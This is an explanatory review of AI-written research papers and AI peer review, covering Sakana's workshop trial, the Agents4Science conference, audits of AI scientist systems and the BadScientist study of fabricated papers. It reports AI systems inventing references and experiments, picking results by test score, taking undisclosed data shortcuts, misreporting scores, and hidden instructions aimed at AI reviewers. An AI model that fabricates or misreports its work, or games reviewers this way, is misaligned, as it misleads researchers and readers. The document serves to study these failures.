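The reviewers reasonably asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should help, and for experiments on other tasks and types of network. The team agreed with these criticisms, which concern how convincing and general the work is, not whether the experiment happened as described.

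The label-noise paper had more obvious faults. It discussed the effect of a correction method without showing any results for it, and claimed consistent findings on an extra dataset with no figure or number to support them. The team gave it 3 out of 10, and the workshop rejected it too. The reviewers may have rejected it for its visible gaps and passed the other paper because its worst flaws were in the code, which would fit the pattern, but the team hasn't published the workshop's reviews of the label-noise paper.

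### A milestone or a low bar

In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues call the result a milestone that signals "the dawn of a new era", and Sakana AI describes the trial as a "Turing Test" of science. These claims have some merit, since a program went from a broad topic to a paper that three human reviewers recommended, with no person writing any of it. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports an estimate by Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, that the paper took under 15 hours and cost about $140. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the magazine that a graduate student might need a full semester for a first accepted workshop paper. However, the $140 presumably covers a single run, and the team chose this paper from 24 write-ups.

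Schneider was unimpressed by the acceptance, and said that a mediocre graduate student would also get one paper in three into a venue that takes 70%. At that rate, someone who submits three average papers can expect about two acceptances and has a 97% chance of at least one. The AI Scientist got one, after people had picked its best work. This doesn't show that it was better than the usual author, though three papers are too few to show that it was worse. Clune himself called its papers "okay but not great", and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

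Another system may have met a stricter standard. According to Scientific American, the company Intology says a paper by its system Zochi passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People checked Zochi's results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers, so this was less of a test of an AI system working alone.

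The workshop trial is strong evidence that by early 2025 a program could write a workshop paper that looked acceptable. It is also another case of human reviewers missing a serious flaw.

### Agents4Science

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe a conference that they organised from Stanford University and the company Together AI. Every paper needed an AI system as its main author, and people could be co-authors. The conference took place online on October 22, 2025. The review had four steps:

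1. The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete, which left 253.
2. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (all since superseded), each scored every paper from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines.
3. The 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or more each went to one human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews.
4. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

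The organisers had adjusted the AI reviewers' instructions until their scores matched human scores on past ICLR papers as closely as possible. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that submitted a paper, adds that the models had sample ICLR reviews to learn from.

The organisers also ran two automated checks. One looked for hidden instructions aimed at the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which was accepted. The other searched the web for every cited work. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in each of the rest. Some of the flagged references may be real works that the search missed, but several authors reported that their AI systems had made up references.

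### How the AI and human scores compared

The three AI reviewers had the same instructions and still disagreed widely:

| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Their scores were moderately correlated, at an average of 0.48 between pairs. But because the first cut used the plain average, Gemini's higher scores could get a paper through. A paper with a 6 from Gemini and a 3, "borderline reject", from each of the others would have averaged 4.0 and gone on to a human expert.

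A distance of 2.73 is large on a scale from 1 to 6. Bianchi and colleagues don't report the experts' average score directly, but this distance allows a rough estimate. Gemini couldn't score above 6, so if it scored nearly all of these papers higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. The AI reviewers' combined average on the same papers was at least 4.0, because papers needed that score to be included. The experts were therefore probably a good deal harsher than the AI panel, even on the papers the panel rated highest.

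GPT-5 and Claude came much closer to the experts' scores. This doesn't by itself show that they can tell good papers from bad, because a reviewer that gives every paper a low score will also be close to a harsh expert. A correlation between AI and human scores on these papers would have been more informative.

The written reviews varied in quality. The AI reviewers caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three noticed that the abstract of another paper didn't match its contents. These errors are useful to catch, and a reader can find them from the PDF alone. But Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert on the same paper suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the ones that worked.

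The organisers rejected 31 (39%) of the 79 papers that the AI panel had passed. Those 31 weren't necessarily unsound, and the organisers took the AI reviews into account when deciding. Nobody can tell how many good papers the AI panel rejected, because no human expert reviewed the other 174.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can catch certain technical problems and may be useful for checking papers before submission or assisting human reviewers. The evidence supports this modest conclusion. They list flattery by AI reviewers and invented references among the main shortcomings, and note that human reviewers found some papers technically correct but uncreative.

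### How much of the work was done by AI

Authors had to state how much AI contributed to each of four stages: the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. They chose the top category, at least 95% AI, for all four stages in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. That 14.9% is about seven papers, although *The Denario project* (2025), which describes an AI research system that wrote one of them, reports five.

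The organisers take the drop as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak. If acceptance were unrelated to AI involvement, we would expect about 11 of the accepted papers to be fully AI-driven. The actual number was four fewer, which could easily be chance. On a looser measure, which counts papers where AI did most of the work at every stage, the share was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). All of these figures rest on authors' own estimates of AI involvement.

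Most of the papers didn't come from AI scientist systems in the strict sense. Authors used a specialised research agent for only 16.7% of the accepted papers, and general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini for the rest.

Agents4Science can also support two readings. It was the first conference to require AI authors, and experts liked some of the work. An economics professor called a simulation of job markets "a really interesting paper" with well-supported results. But many of the papers had human co-authors, and humans made the final selection. The bar was also lower than the 19% acceptance rate suggests, because the rate depends on how weak the other submissions were. Denario's accepted paper came from a run on a laptop with a very limited dataset and five passes of training, and Denario's makers say the paper would need improvements before they could consider sending it to a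 journal.

The larger gap is that the organisers describe checks on references and hidden instructions, but none on whether the code did what the paper said. This matters because papers that propose a method usually depend on experiments, and *Science or Slop?* (2026) classifies 171 of the 247 submissions it reuses as papers of this kind. Later automated audits of the submissions examined whether the code matched the papers.

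Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written papers and requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Sui also admitted that journals and conferences usually can't detect AI-written work reliably. Reviewers at the 2025 workshop knew that some of the papers were AI-written, but reviewers elsewhere may not be warned.

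## Flaws that the finished paper does not show

The AI Scientist's workshop paper was unsound even though nobody had told the system to deceive the reviewers. An AI scientist system can produce an unsound paper by taking a shortcut with the data, choosing its best-looking result, or misdescribing what its code did. These flaws arise without any intent to deceive, unlike those in the fabricated papers that researchers commission to test AI reviewers. Some are visible in the text, but the evidence for many is only in the code, the logs or experiments that the paper leaves out.

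### Early papers with flaws on the surface

The first AI-written papers were often bad in ways that a reader could see. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the 2024 version on recommender systems (programs that predict, for example, which films a user will like) and asked for ways to save energy. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers:

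- Four contained wrong or invented numbers.
- Four had faults such as missing figures, repeated figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here".
- The median paper cited five works.
- One claimed to save energy because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although it used more memory.

A careful reader could reject most of these without opening the code, but other faults were harder to detect. One experiment was supposed to compare the values 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a setting, but the code kept it at 2. The system also never reran the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared more accurate, although Beel and colleagues say an accuracy gain is impossible by design.

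The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, often because they used only one small dataset, though the auditors had supplied no other. It missed every serious flaw the auditors had found. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections are weak evidence that it could recognise bad work.

This audit was small and used one simple template and GPT-4o, but other early results were no better. *MLR-Bench* (2025), which introduced a set of 201 research tasks taken from conference workshops, found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases.

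### Three faults, tested one at a time

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that are harder to see. They tested the template-free version of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, a system that can take a research task through to a finished paper. They looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks (standard test datasets) on which good results come easily
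- data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training
- misuse of metrics, such as reporting only the most flattering measure
- picking results after the fact, by trying many things and reporting the one that came out best.

Real datasets were unsuitable because the models might have been trained on them, so the researchers invented a task. A program must sort strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, which might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers made the data themselves, they knew how hard each dataset was and how high a program could score without cheating.

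To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 datasets under random code names, listed the best known score for each, and asked for four. Easier datasets had higher scores, so the scores revealed the difficulty. When The AI Scientist could see the scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it couldn't, which is close to the 20% expected by chance. These figures cover only the research ideas that named their datasets, about a third of the total. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the randomly ordered list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. In both cases, a finished paper would show only the four chosen datasets and their results, so a reader wouldn't know about the other 16.

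To test for leakage, the researchers flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score meant that something had gone wrong. Neither system trained on the test data in its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist exceeded the ceiling in five runs and scored 100% in three of them. It had often used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, in one case to work faster, according to its logs. It didn't mention the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist didn't always mention it in its papers.

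In this test, a score of 97% was clearly suspect because the data had a 70% ceiling. Real benchmarks seldom have a known ceiling, so the same shortcut would look like a very good result.

To test how the systems choose metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They then corrupted the test data so that one measure looked worse. Agent Laboratory mostly reported the measure that the instructions listed first. When that was the shape measure, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten where it looked worse. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as the F1 score. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, and the results support this. But the choices were arbitrary, and a reader would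 normally assume there was a reason for them.

### Picking results after the fact

The evidence is clearest for the fourth fault. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of a method, and a test set that they use once at the end. In both systems, the component that picks the best experiment could also see the test scores.

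Luo and colleagues checked whether it relied on them. They took sets of five finished experiments in which the same ones did best in training, validation and testing. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score and the worst had the best. A component that ignored test scores would have gone on choosing as before. These are the results of 200 trials in each condition:

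| Experiment picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In about half of the trials, The AI Scientist picked the worst experiment when only the test score favoured it. The reversed records look strange, and a careful researcher might also hesitate over a method that does well in validation and badly in testing. That could partly explain why the system picked the top experiment less often, but not why it preferred the worst one.

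The trials show that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the results in a finished paper. That depends on how many things a system tries and how much test data it has.

### Ten variants on the same test data

Suppose a standard method is right 80% of the time. A system invents ten variants of it, none of them really better or worse, and tries each on the same 1,000 test examples. The scores will vary by chance, typically by about 1.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000). They might look like this:

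| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (%) | 79.1 | 80.4 | 78.6 | **81.9** | 80.2 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 79.6 |

The system writes a paper about variant 4. Its score of 81.9% is ordinary, because the highest of ten independent scores averages about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. With 50 variants, the winner would average about 82.8%. On new data, variant 4 would fall back to 80%. Real variants tend to get the same examples wrong, so picking the highest score usually inflates it by less than this, but still inflates it.

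Everything in the paper can be true. The method section describes variant 4 correctly, the table gives 81.9% against 80% for the standard method, and both numbers match the logs. Anyone who runs the final code on the same test set gets 81.9% again. The writing model can also add an explanation for the gain, since language models are good at explaining results, including accidental ones.

Now suppose that a researcher has only one idea, variant 4, tests it once and gets 81.9%. This second paper could be identical to the first word for word, but it is better evidence because its author had one chance to get lucky instead of ten. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reviewer could fairly say that the gain is small and ask for error bars, but error bars around variant 4 wouldn't account for the nine variants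 that the paper leaves out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes the same point about studies that use language models as research tools, where the reader of the final paper can't tell a result selected this way from a genuine discovery.

The system could have avoided the problem by using the validation set to choose a variant and testing only that one. On average, it would then have found no improvement.

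Something similar can happen in Jr. AI Scientist, a University of Tokyo system that tries to improve on an existing human-written paper. It modifies its method for up to 50 rounds and stops when the method beats the original. The team admits that some of the successes may be due to chance. One of the papers the team submitted to Agents4Science reported a rise from 0.9129 to 0.9188 in a measure of how well a program recognises unfamiliar kinds of images. The AI reviewers criticised the small samples, single runs and modest gain, but did not mention how many attempts had come before.

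Newer models still pick favourable results, at least in data analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, compared with the 5% expected from a test fixed in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen the tests after looking at the data.

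That request more or less encourages an agent to search for something. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used a more neutral request, which explicitly allowed agents to conclude that nothing in the data could forecast financial returns. Four agents still reported a successful forecast in 16% to 44% of samples that contained no signal, while a conventional statistical test gave a false positive in 8%. Liu then told the three commercial agents to report success only at the 5% significance level, after accounting for everything they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. Opus 5.5's detection rate for the strongest signals fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. An agent's instructions therefore strongly affect how often it reports chance findings, and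 a paper's readers may never see those instructions.

### Text that departs from the results

In the ten-variants example, the paper describes its one experiment accurately. The developers of Jr. AI Scientist checked their system's papers by hand against the code and results, and found some that described their experiments inaccurately. They report what they found with unusual frankness in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*.

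One recurring problem was in experiments where a program had to distinguish images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. By convention, each batch of images that the program processed contained only one of the two kinds. The system often wrote code that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch, which revealed information about which kind the batch contained and falsely improved the results. The team says that a human expert would recognise the mistake immediately. A reader of a paper that mentioned only "normalisation" probably wouldn't, because the problem lies in how the code forms the batches. None of the three papers that the team selected for release contained invalid methods of this kind.

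They did have problems in the writing:

- They described additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. These were in the analysis sections, where a false claim is less noticeable than in the main results.
- One described a processing step that existed in the code as an option but that the system hadn't used.
- They claimed to see things in the figures that the figures didn't show.

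Some of the exaggeration may come from the prompts, not just from the model. The prompt that has the model check the draft for inconsistencies also includes an instruction to suggest ways of making claims more compelling instead of "flagging claims as overstated".

During development, when an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the writing agent often invented them, and the review score improved. Forbidding invention helped less than giving the agent complete, well-organised results to write from. The team also compared drafts using DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers. In one case, drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50 contained more invented numbers and claims than the draft the team selected, which scored 6. The comparison covers only a few drafts, but it is a good reason not to treat a higher score as a sign of a more truthful paper.

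The team concludes that current AI reviewers cannot detect when the text departs from the actual results, because they see only the text. The team infers this from how the reviewers work rather than from a measured detection rate. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a reviewer can still notice an invented table if it contradicts another part of the paper.

### Detection with and without the logs

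Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the code and logs helps a model detect the four faults they studied. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the fault and half without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to tell them apart. They told the model what to look for. In one condition they gave it only the paper, and in the other they added the code and logs.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with code and logs | Faults detected, paper alone | Faults detected, with code and logs |
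|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Picking results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

When given only the paper, the model performed at about chance level. It was worst at finding results picked after the fact, as the ten-variants example would suggest.

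Neither system leaked data by itself, so the researchers created the leakage cases by editing the code and changing the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no trace of the fault and no reader could have done better than chance. The leakage result would then be a poor measure of how well AI reviewers read, but it would still illustrate the problem, since real leakage can also leave no trace in a paper.

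Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was small by 2025 standards, wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects even when it had all the materials. A current model would probably make better use of the logs, but it couldn't recover information that isn't in the paper.

### Audits of systems in 2026

More recent audits show real but uneven progress. The broadest is in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026), by a team at Google Cloud. The team gave five AI scientist systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, five problems in computer engineering, such as scheduling database transactions, and compared the 75 resulting papers with their code.

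| System | Main score reproduced | Method matches code | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (template-free) | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

The team that designed the audit also built ScientistOne, the system that came out best, and based both on the same principles. The team warns against comparing The AI Scientist's 5 out of 15 with the other systems' figures, because these problems didn't suit its design. A score can also fail to reproduce without being false. Several of AutoResearchClaw's scores failed because the program needed helper files that were missing when the auditors reran it.

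Other failures were misreporting. In four papers by The AI Scientist, the writing model presented the code from one experiment as the solution but reported the score from another. One paper reported 25.39 when the chosen program had scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers gave a lower score than the true one, so some of it may be confusion. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent never sees how the program works, and makes up a method from information about the experiments. Even ScientistOne, which checks each claim against its source, described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model when the code was a fixed set of routing rules.

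The basics have improved a lot since Beel and colleagues' audit. All 75 runs produced code and a complete paper, although 16 needed a restart for technical reasons. Invented references, which a reader can look up, have become rare in systems that take citations from a database. But in several systems the code still matches the method poorly, and a reader can't detect this from the paper alone.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, measured how often a paper's claims did not match its sources, code or experiments. The rate for their own system was 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the task and the type of mismatch, and three other systems had higher rates in every comparison. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists papers that name a dataset while their code uses synthetic data or a small part of the real set. Luo and colleagues had found the same shortcut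 a year earlier.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment with general-purpose agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 for model use. They reviewed the logs and all the code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the results didn't support them.

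The original papers' authors still firmly rejected both AI-written papers. One wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and both objected to conclusions drawn from poorly chosen or limited experiments. These serious flaws were visible in the text. The agent's own AI reviewer, which had read only the PDF of the first paper, had also called the test cases "hand-picked".

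## Fabricated papers sent to AI reviewers

An AI scientist system told to deceive is a harder test for an AI reviewer than one that takes shortcuts, because it can skip the experiments and invent whatever results suit the paper. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), one language model wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place, and three others reviewed them. No person took part in the decisions, so the study measures what AI reviewers accept. Sakana's workshop trial could not measure this because its reviewers were human.

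### How the experiment worked

The writing program is a stripped-down descendant of the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. Jiang and colleagues kept its most basic writing prompts and removed the experiments. The process had four steps:

1. GPT-5 thought up 25 research topics typical of ICLR submissions, such as small language models that run on a device using less than one watt.
2. For each topic, GPT-5 invented results, drew figures and tables from them, and wrote a complete paper. The researchers tried six sets of instructions for making the papers persuasive, and produced four papers per topic with each set.
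3. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, each reviewed every paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.
4. The program averaged the three scores and accepted the paper if the average reached a pass mark.

That makes 600 papers, or 100 for each set of instructions. The team also submitted the study to Agents4Science, where it won a best paper award, according to the *BadScientist* project page. Agents4Science's automated *Code Audit Report* (2025) on that submission found the same numbers of topics and papers in the code, but no raw results.

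The reviewers saw only the paper, as most human reviewers do. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers, got no feedback from them and hid no instructions in the text. A determined fraudster could use all three, so in that respect the test was fairly easy for the reviewers. Because every paper was fabricated, the acceptance rate is also the false acceptance rate.

### Two pass marks, one point apart

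AI reviewers often give generous scores, so a pass mark borrowed from a human conference would have made the result hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues instead ran the same three reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, chosen to match the conference's mix of scores and decisions. They used the results to set two pass marks:

- **7**, the mark at which the reviewers' acceptance rate on the real papers came closest to ICLR's own rate of 31.7%.
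- **6.667**, the lowest mark at which at least half of the real papers at or above it were, by the researchers' estimate, papers that ICLR had accepted.

The two marks are one point apart in total score. Each of the three reviewers gives a whole number, so an average of 7 means a total of 21 points and an average of 6.667 means a total of 20. A paper with scores of 7, 7 and 7 passes both marks, and one with 7, 7 and 6 passes only the lower one.

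| Papers | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, lowest of the six sets | 32% | 49% |
| Fabricated, highest of the six sets | 67% | 82% |
| Real ICLR 2025 submissions | about 32%, by design | not reported |

In that set, 15 of the 100 papers had a total of exactly 20, so a single point from one reviewer accounts for the difference between 67% and 82%.

The 32% for real submissions can fairly be compared only with the first column. More real papers would pass at the lower mark. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many, but by their definition at least half of the papers above the mark had to be accepted ones. ICLR accepted about 32 of every 100 papers in the sample, so no more than about 64 could have been above the mark. The 82% is higher than that limit, but the 49% could be lower than the rate for real papers.

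With the acceptance threshold set at 7, the reviewers accepted the least successful set of fabricated papers about as often as real submissions, and the most successful set about twice as often. These figures are approximate, because total scores are whole numbers and the researchers could only get close to a 31.7% acceptance rate. The 100 papers in each set also share 25 topics, so they are less informative than 100 unrelated papers. Still, a gap of 35 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

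The three reviewers scored fabricated papers as highly as real ones, or higher, and general leniency doesn't explain this either. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist accepted about two-thirds of real submissions with its usual prompt, so it would not have been surprising if it had also accepted many fabricated papers. Jiang and colleagues removed most of the effect of leniency by using real papers to set the score needed for acceptance.

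Real submissions are a modest standard, though, because human reviewers had rejected two-thirds of them. The AI reviewers' scores didn't strongly predict which ones were rejected. ICLR had accepted only about half of the real papers that reached 6.667.

### 82% or 18%

The study's best-known figure differs between the preprint and the published paper. The abstract of the October 2025 preprint gives acceptance rates of "up to 82.0%". The abstract of *BadScientist* (2026) in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gives "up to 18%" but is otherwise the same.

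An error in the ACL abstract is the likelier explanation:

- 18 is what remains when 82 is subtracted from 100, so someone may have entered the rejection rate by mistake.
- A maximum of 18% would be well below the rate for real submissions. The researchers would hardly have called that evidence of "systematic vulnerabilities", as both abstracts do.
- The number has gone astray elsewhere. In the copy of the abstract on the NeurIPS website, the sentence reads "acceptance rates up to ." with nothing before the full stop.
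- *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a later study of how AI research and AI review adapt to each other, cites the 2026 version of the paper for rates of up to 82%.

Jiang and colleagues could still have changed the experiment for the conference and gotten a much lower result. The 82% figure is probably right, but it should be quoted with a note about the discrepancy. The other results here come from the preprint.

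The 82% acceptance rate, if correct, is the highest result from six sets of instructions, at the easier of two pass marks. It measures acceptance by three AI reviewers in an experiment, not by a conference.

### Reviewers who raise doubts and pass the paper

Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge whether each review explicitly raised a concern about the paper's integrity. In the set that drew the most warnings, at least one reviewer raised such a concern about 51.7% of the papers. In several other sets, the figure was between 30% and 34%.

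They then counted concern-acceptance conflicts, in which a reviewer doubts a paper's integrity and still gives it a passing score:

| Reviewer | Papers it raised concerns about, in the set with the most warnings | Share of such papers it still passed, across the six sets |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.6% | 26% to 52% |
| o4-mini | 5.7% | 50% to 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% to 75% |

The 100% conflict rate for o4-mini comes from three sets in which it raised concerns about only around four, two and five papers. That is weak support for Jiang and colleagues' description of it as the most contradictory of the three models. GPT-4.1's range is also based on few papers. In the set where it raised the most concerns, its conflict rate was 57.1%, which is what four papers out of seven would give.

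The figures for o3 are more reliable, because it raised concerns about roughly 45 papers in that set alone. Depending on the instructions, o3 passed between a quarter and a half of the papers whose integrity it had questioned. This is good evidence that the conflict is common, at least in o3.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often o3 passed the papers it raised no integrity concerns about, so their result isn't evidence that o3 ignored the concerns it did raise. A reviewer that passes 40% of the papers it raises concerns about and 80% of the others is taking its concerns into account, though perhaps not enough. The result also depends on GPT-5's judgment of what counts as an integrity concern, and the researchers report no human check of its labels.

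Passing a paper despite some suspicion can be reasonable, because suspicion isn't proof and many honest papers have surprising results. A human reviewer can describe the problem in the comments and rely on the area chair to investigate. Here there was no area chair, and the program used only the overall scores.

Averaging the scores weakens a warning further. Suppose o3 flags a paper as possibly fabricated and scores it 5, while the other two reviewers give no warning and score it 8 each. The total is 21, so the paper passes even though the only reviewer that flagged it would have rejected it. In the set with the most warnings, o3 would usually have been the only reviewer to give one, since o4-mini and GPT-4.1 together added only about one percentage point to the share of papers with a warning. The study's mathematical guarantee for panels covers random noise in the scores, not fabrication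 that most of the reviewers miss.

### Asking for an integrity check

Jiang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the reviewers to look for fabrication, using a new set of 100 papers, half fabricated and half real ICLR submissions. In the first version, each model wrote a normal review and also had to label the paper "AI-Fabricated" or "Non-Fabricated", with quotations as evidence. In the second, the model gave only the label and the evidence.

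The first version led the reviewers to flag more papers but also to accept more. The share of papers with at least one integrity warning rose from 57% to 86%. The share accepted rose from 28% to 44% at a threshold of 7, and from 37% to 58% at a threshold of 6.667.

Nearly all of the extra warnings came from o3, whose warning rate rose from 51% to 84%. The rate for o4-mini barely changed, and GPT-4.1 stopped issuing warnings. Neither o4-mini nor GPT-4.1 labeled any of the fabricated papers as fabricated. Perhaps labeling a paper genuine leads a model to then score it higher, but the study doesn't test this or any other explanation.

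The rise in acceptance isn't necessarily bad, because half of the papers were real. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the 16 additional acceptances at the mark of 7 were fabricated papers. If most were real papers of good quality, the change could have been an improvement. The result does show that asking reviewers to check integrity doesn't make them stricter overall.

Without the integrity check, the reviewers raised concerns about 57% of the papers in this half-real set. In the main test, where every paper was fabricated, they never raised concerns about more than 52%. If the two numbers are comparable, the reviewers doubted real papers at least as often as fabricated ones, so their warnings were of little help in telling the two apart.

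The labels themselves can be checked directly:

| Model and task | Fabricated papers labelled as fabricated | Real papers labelled as fabricated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and label | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, label only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review and label | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, label only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and label | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, label only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

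Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 100 papers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so five of the six results are consistent with guessing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that detection barely beats chance, which is fair for those five, but o3's 67% is clearly better than chance.

o3 still wouldn't be much use to a conference for catching fabricated papers. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submissions are fabricated. With the error rates in the first row, o3 would catch about 4 of them but also accuse about 43 honest papers, so only one accusation in twelve would be correct. Acting on every warning from a reviewer like this would therefore harm many honest papers. Jiang and colleagues advise requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper can pass.

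The question may have caused some of the false alarms, because the researchers describe the task as detecting AI-generated content, while the labels refer to fabrication. Scientists often use chatbots to polish the text of real papers, so a model that correctly noticed this in an honest paper might have labelled it "AI-Fabricated". It might also have given that label to an AI-written paper based on real experiments.

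### The missing comparison

*BadScientist* compares papers that GPT-5 invented with papers that people submitted to ICLR. The two groups differ in whether the results are real, who wrote the text, and how hard the writer was trying to persuade. Any of these differences could have raised the invented papers' scores. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which changing only a paper's rhetoric changed AI reviewers' scores. The writer and reviewers in *BadScientist* were also all OpenAI models, and the reviewers may have preferred a style close to their own.

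A better test would also have GPT-5 run real experiments on the same topics and write honest papers about whatever it found. Equal acceptance rates would mean that reviewers couldn't detect fabrication, while a higher rate for the honest papers would mean they had some ability to detect it, even if they still accepted many fabricated papers. GPT-5 also received instructions about persuasion for every fabricated paper, so the study can't show how much those instructions helped.

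The study shows that acceptance by these reviewers, working from the text alone, is poor evidence that anyone ran the experiments. No reviewer could have caught all of these papers, because invented results can read just like real ones if they are consistent. Accepting one therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was careless.

### Agents that had to run their experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, though they use newer systems. They gave research topics to three coding agents: Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. The agents had real computing time and short guidelines requiring them to run proper experiments. Each agent produced 39 papers.

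The researchers sent all 117 of the agents' papers and 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025 to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. It gives a score but no decision, so the researchers read its reviews and classified each as an acceptance or a rejection. They also checked the agents' papers by hand against the code and results.

| Papers | Text doesn't match the code or results | Accepted by the text-only reviewer |
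|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | not checked | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | not checked | 52% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 41% |
| Codex | 5% | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 5% |

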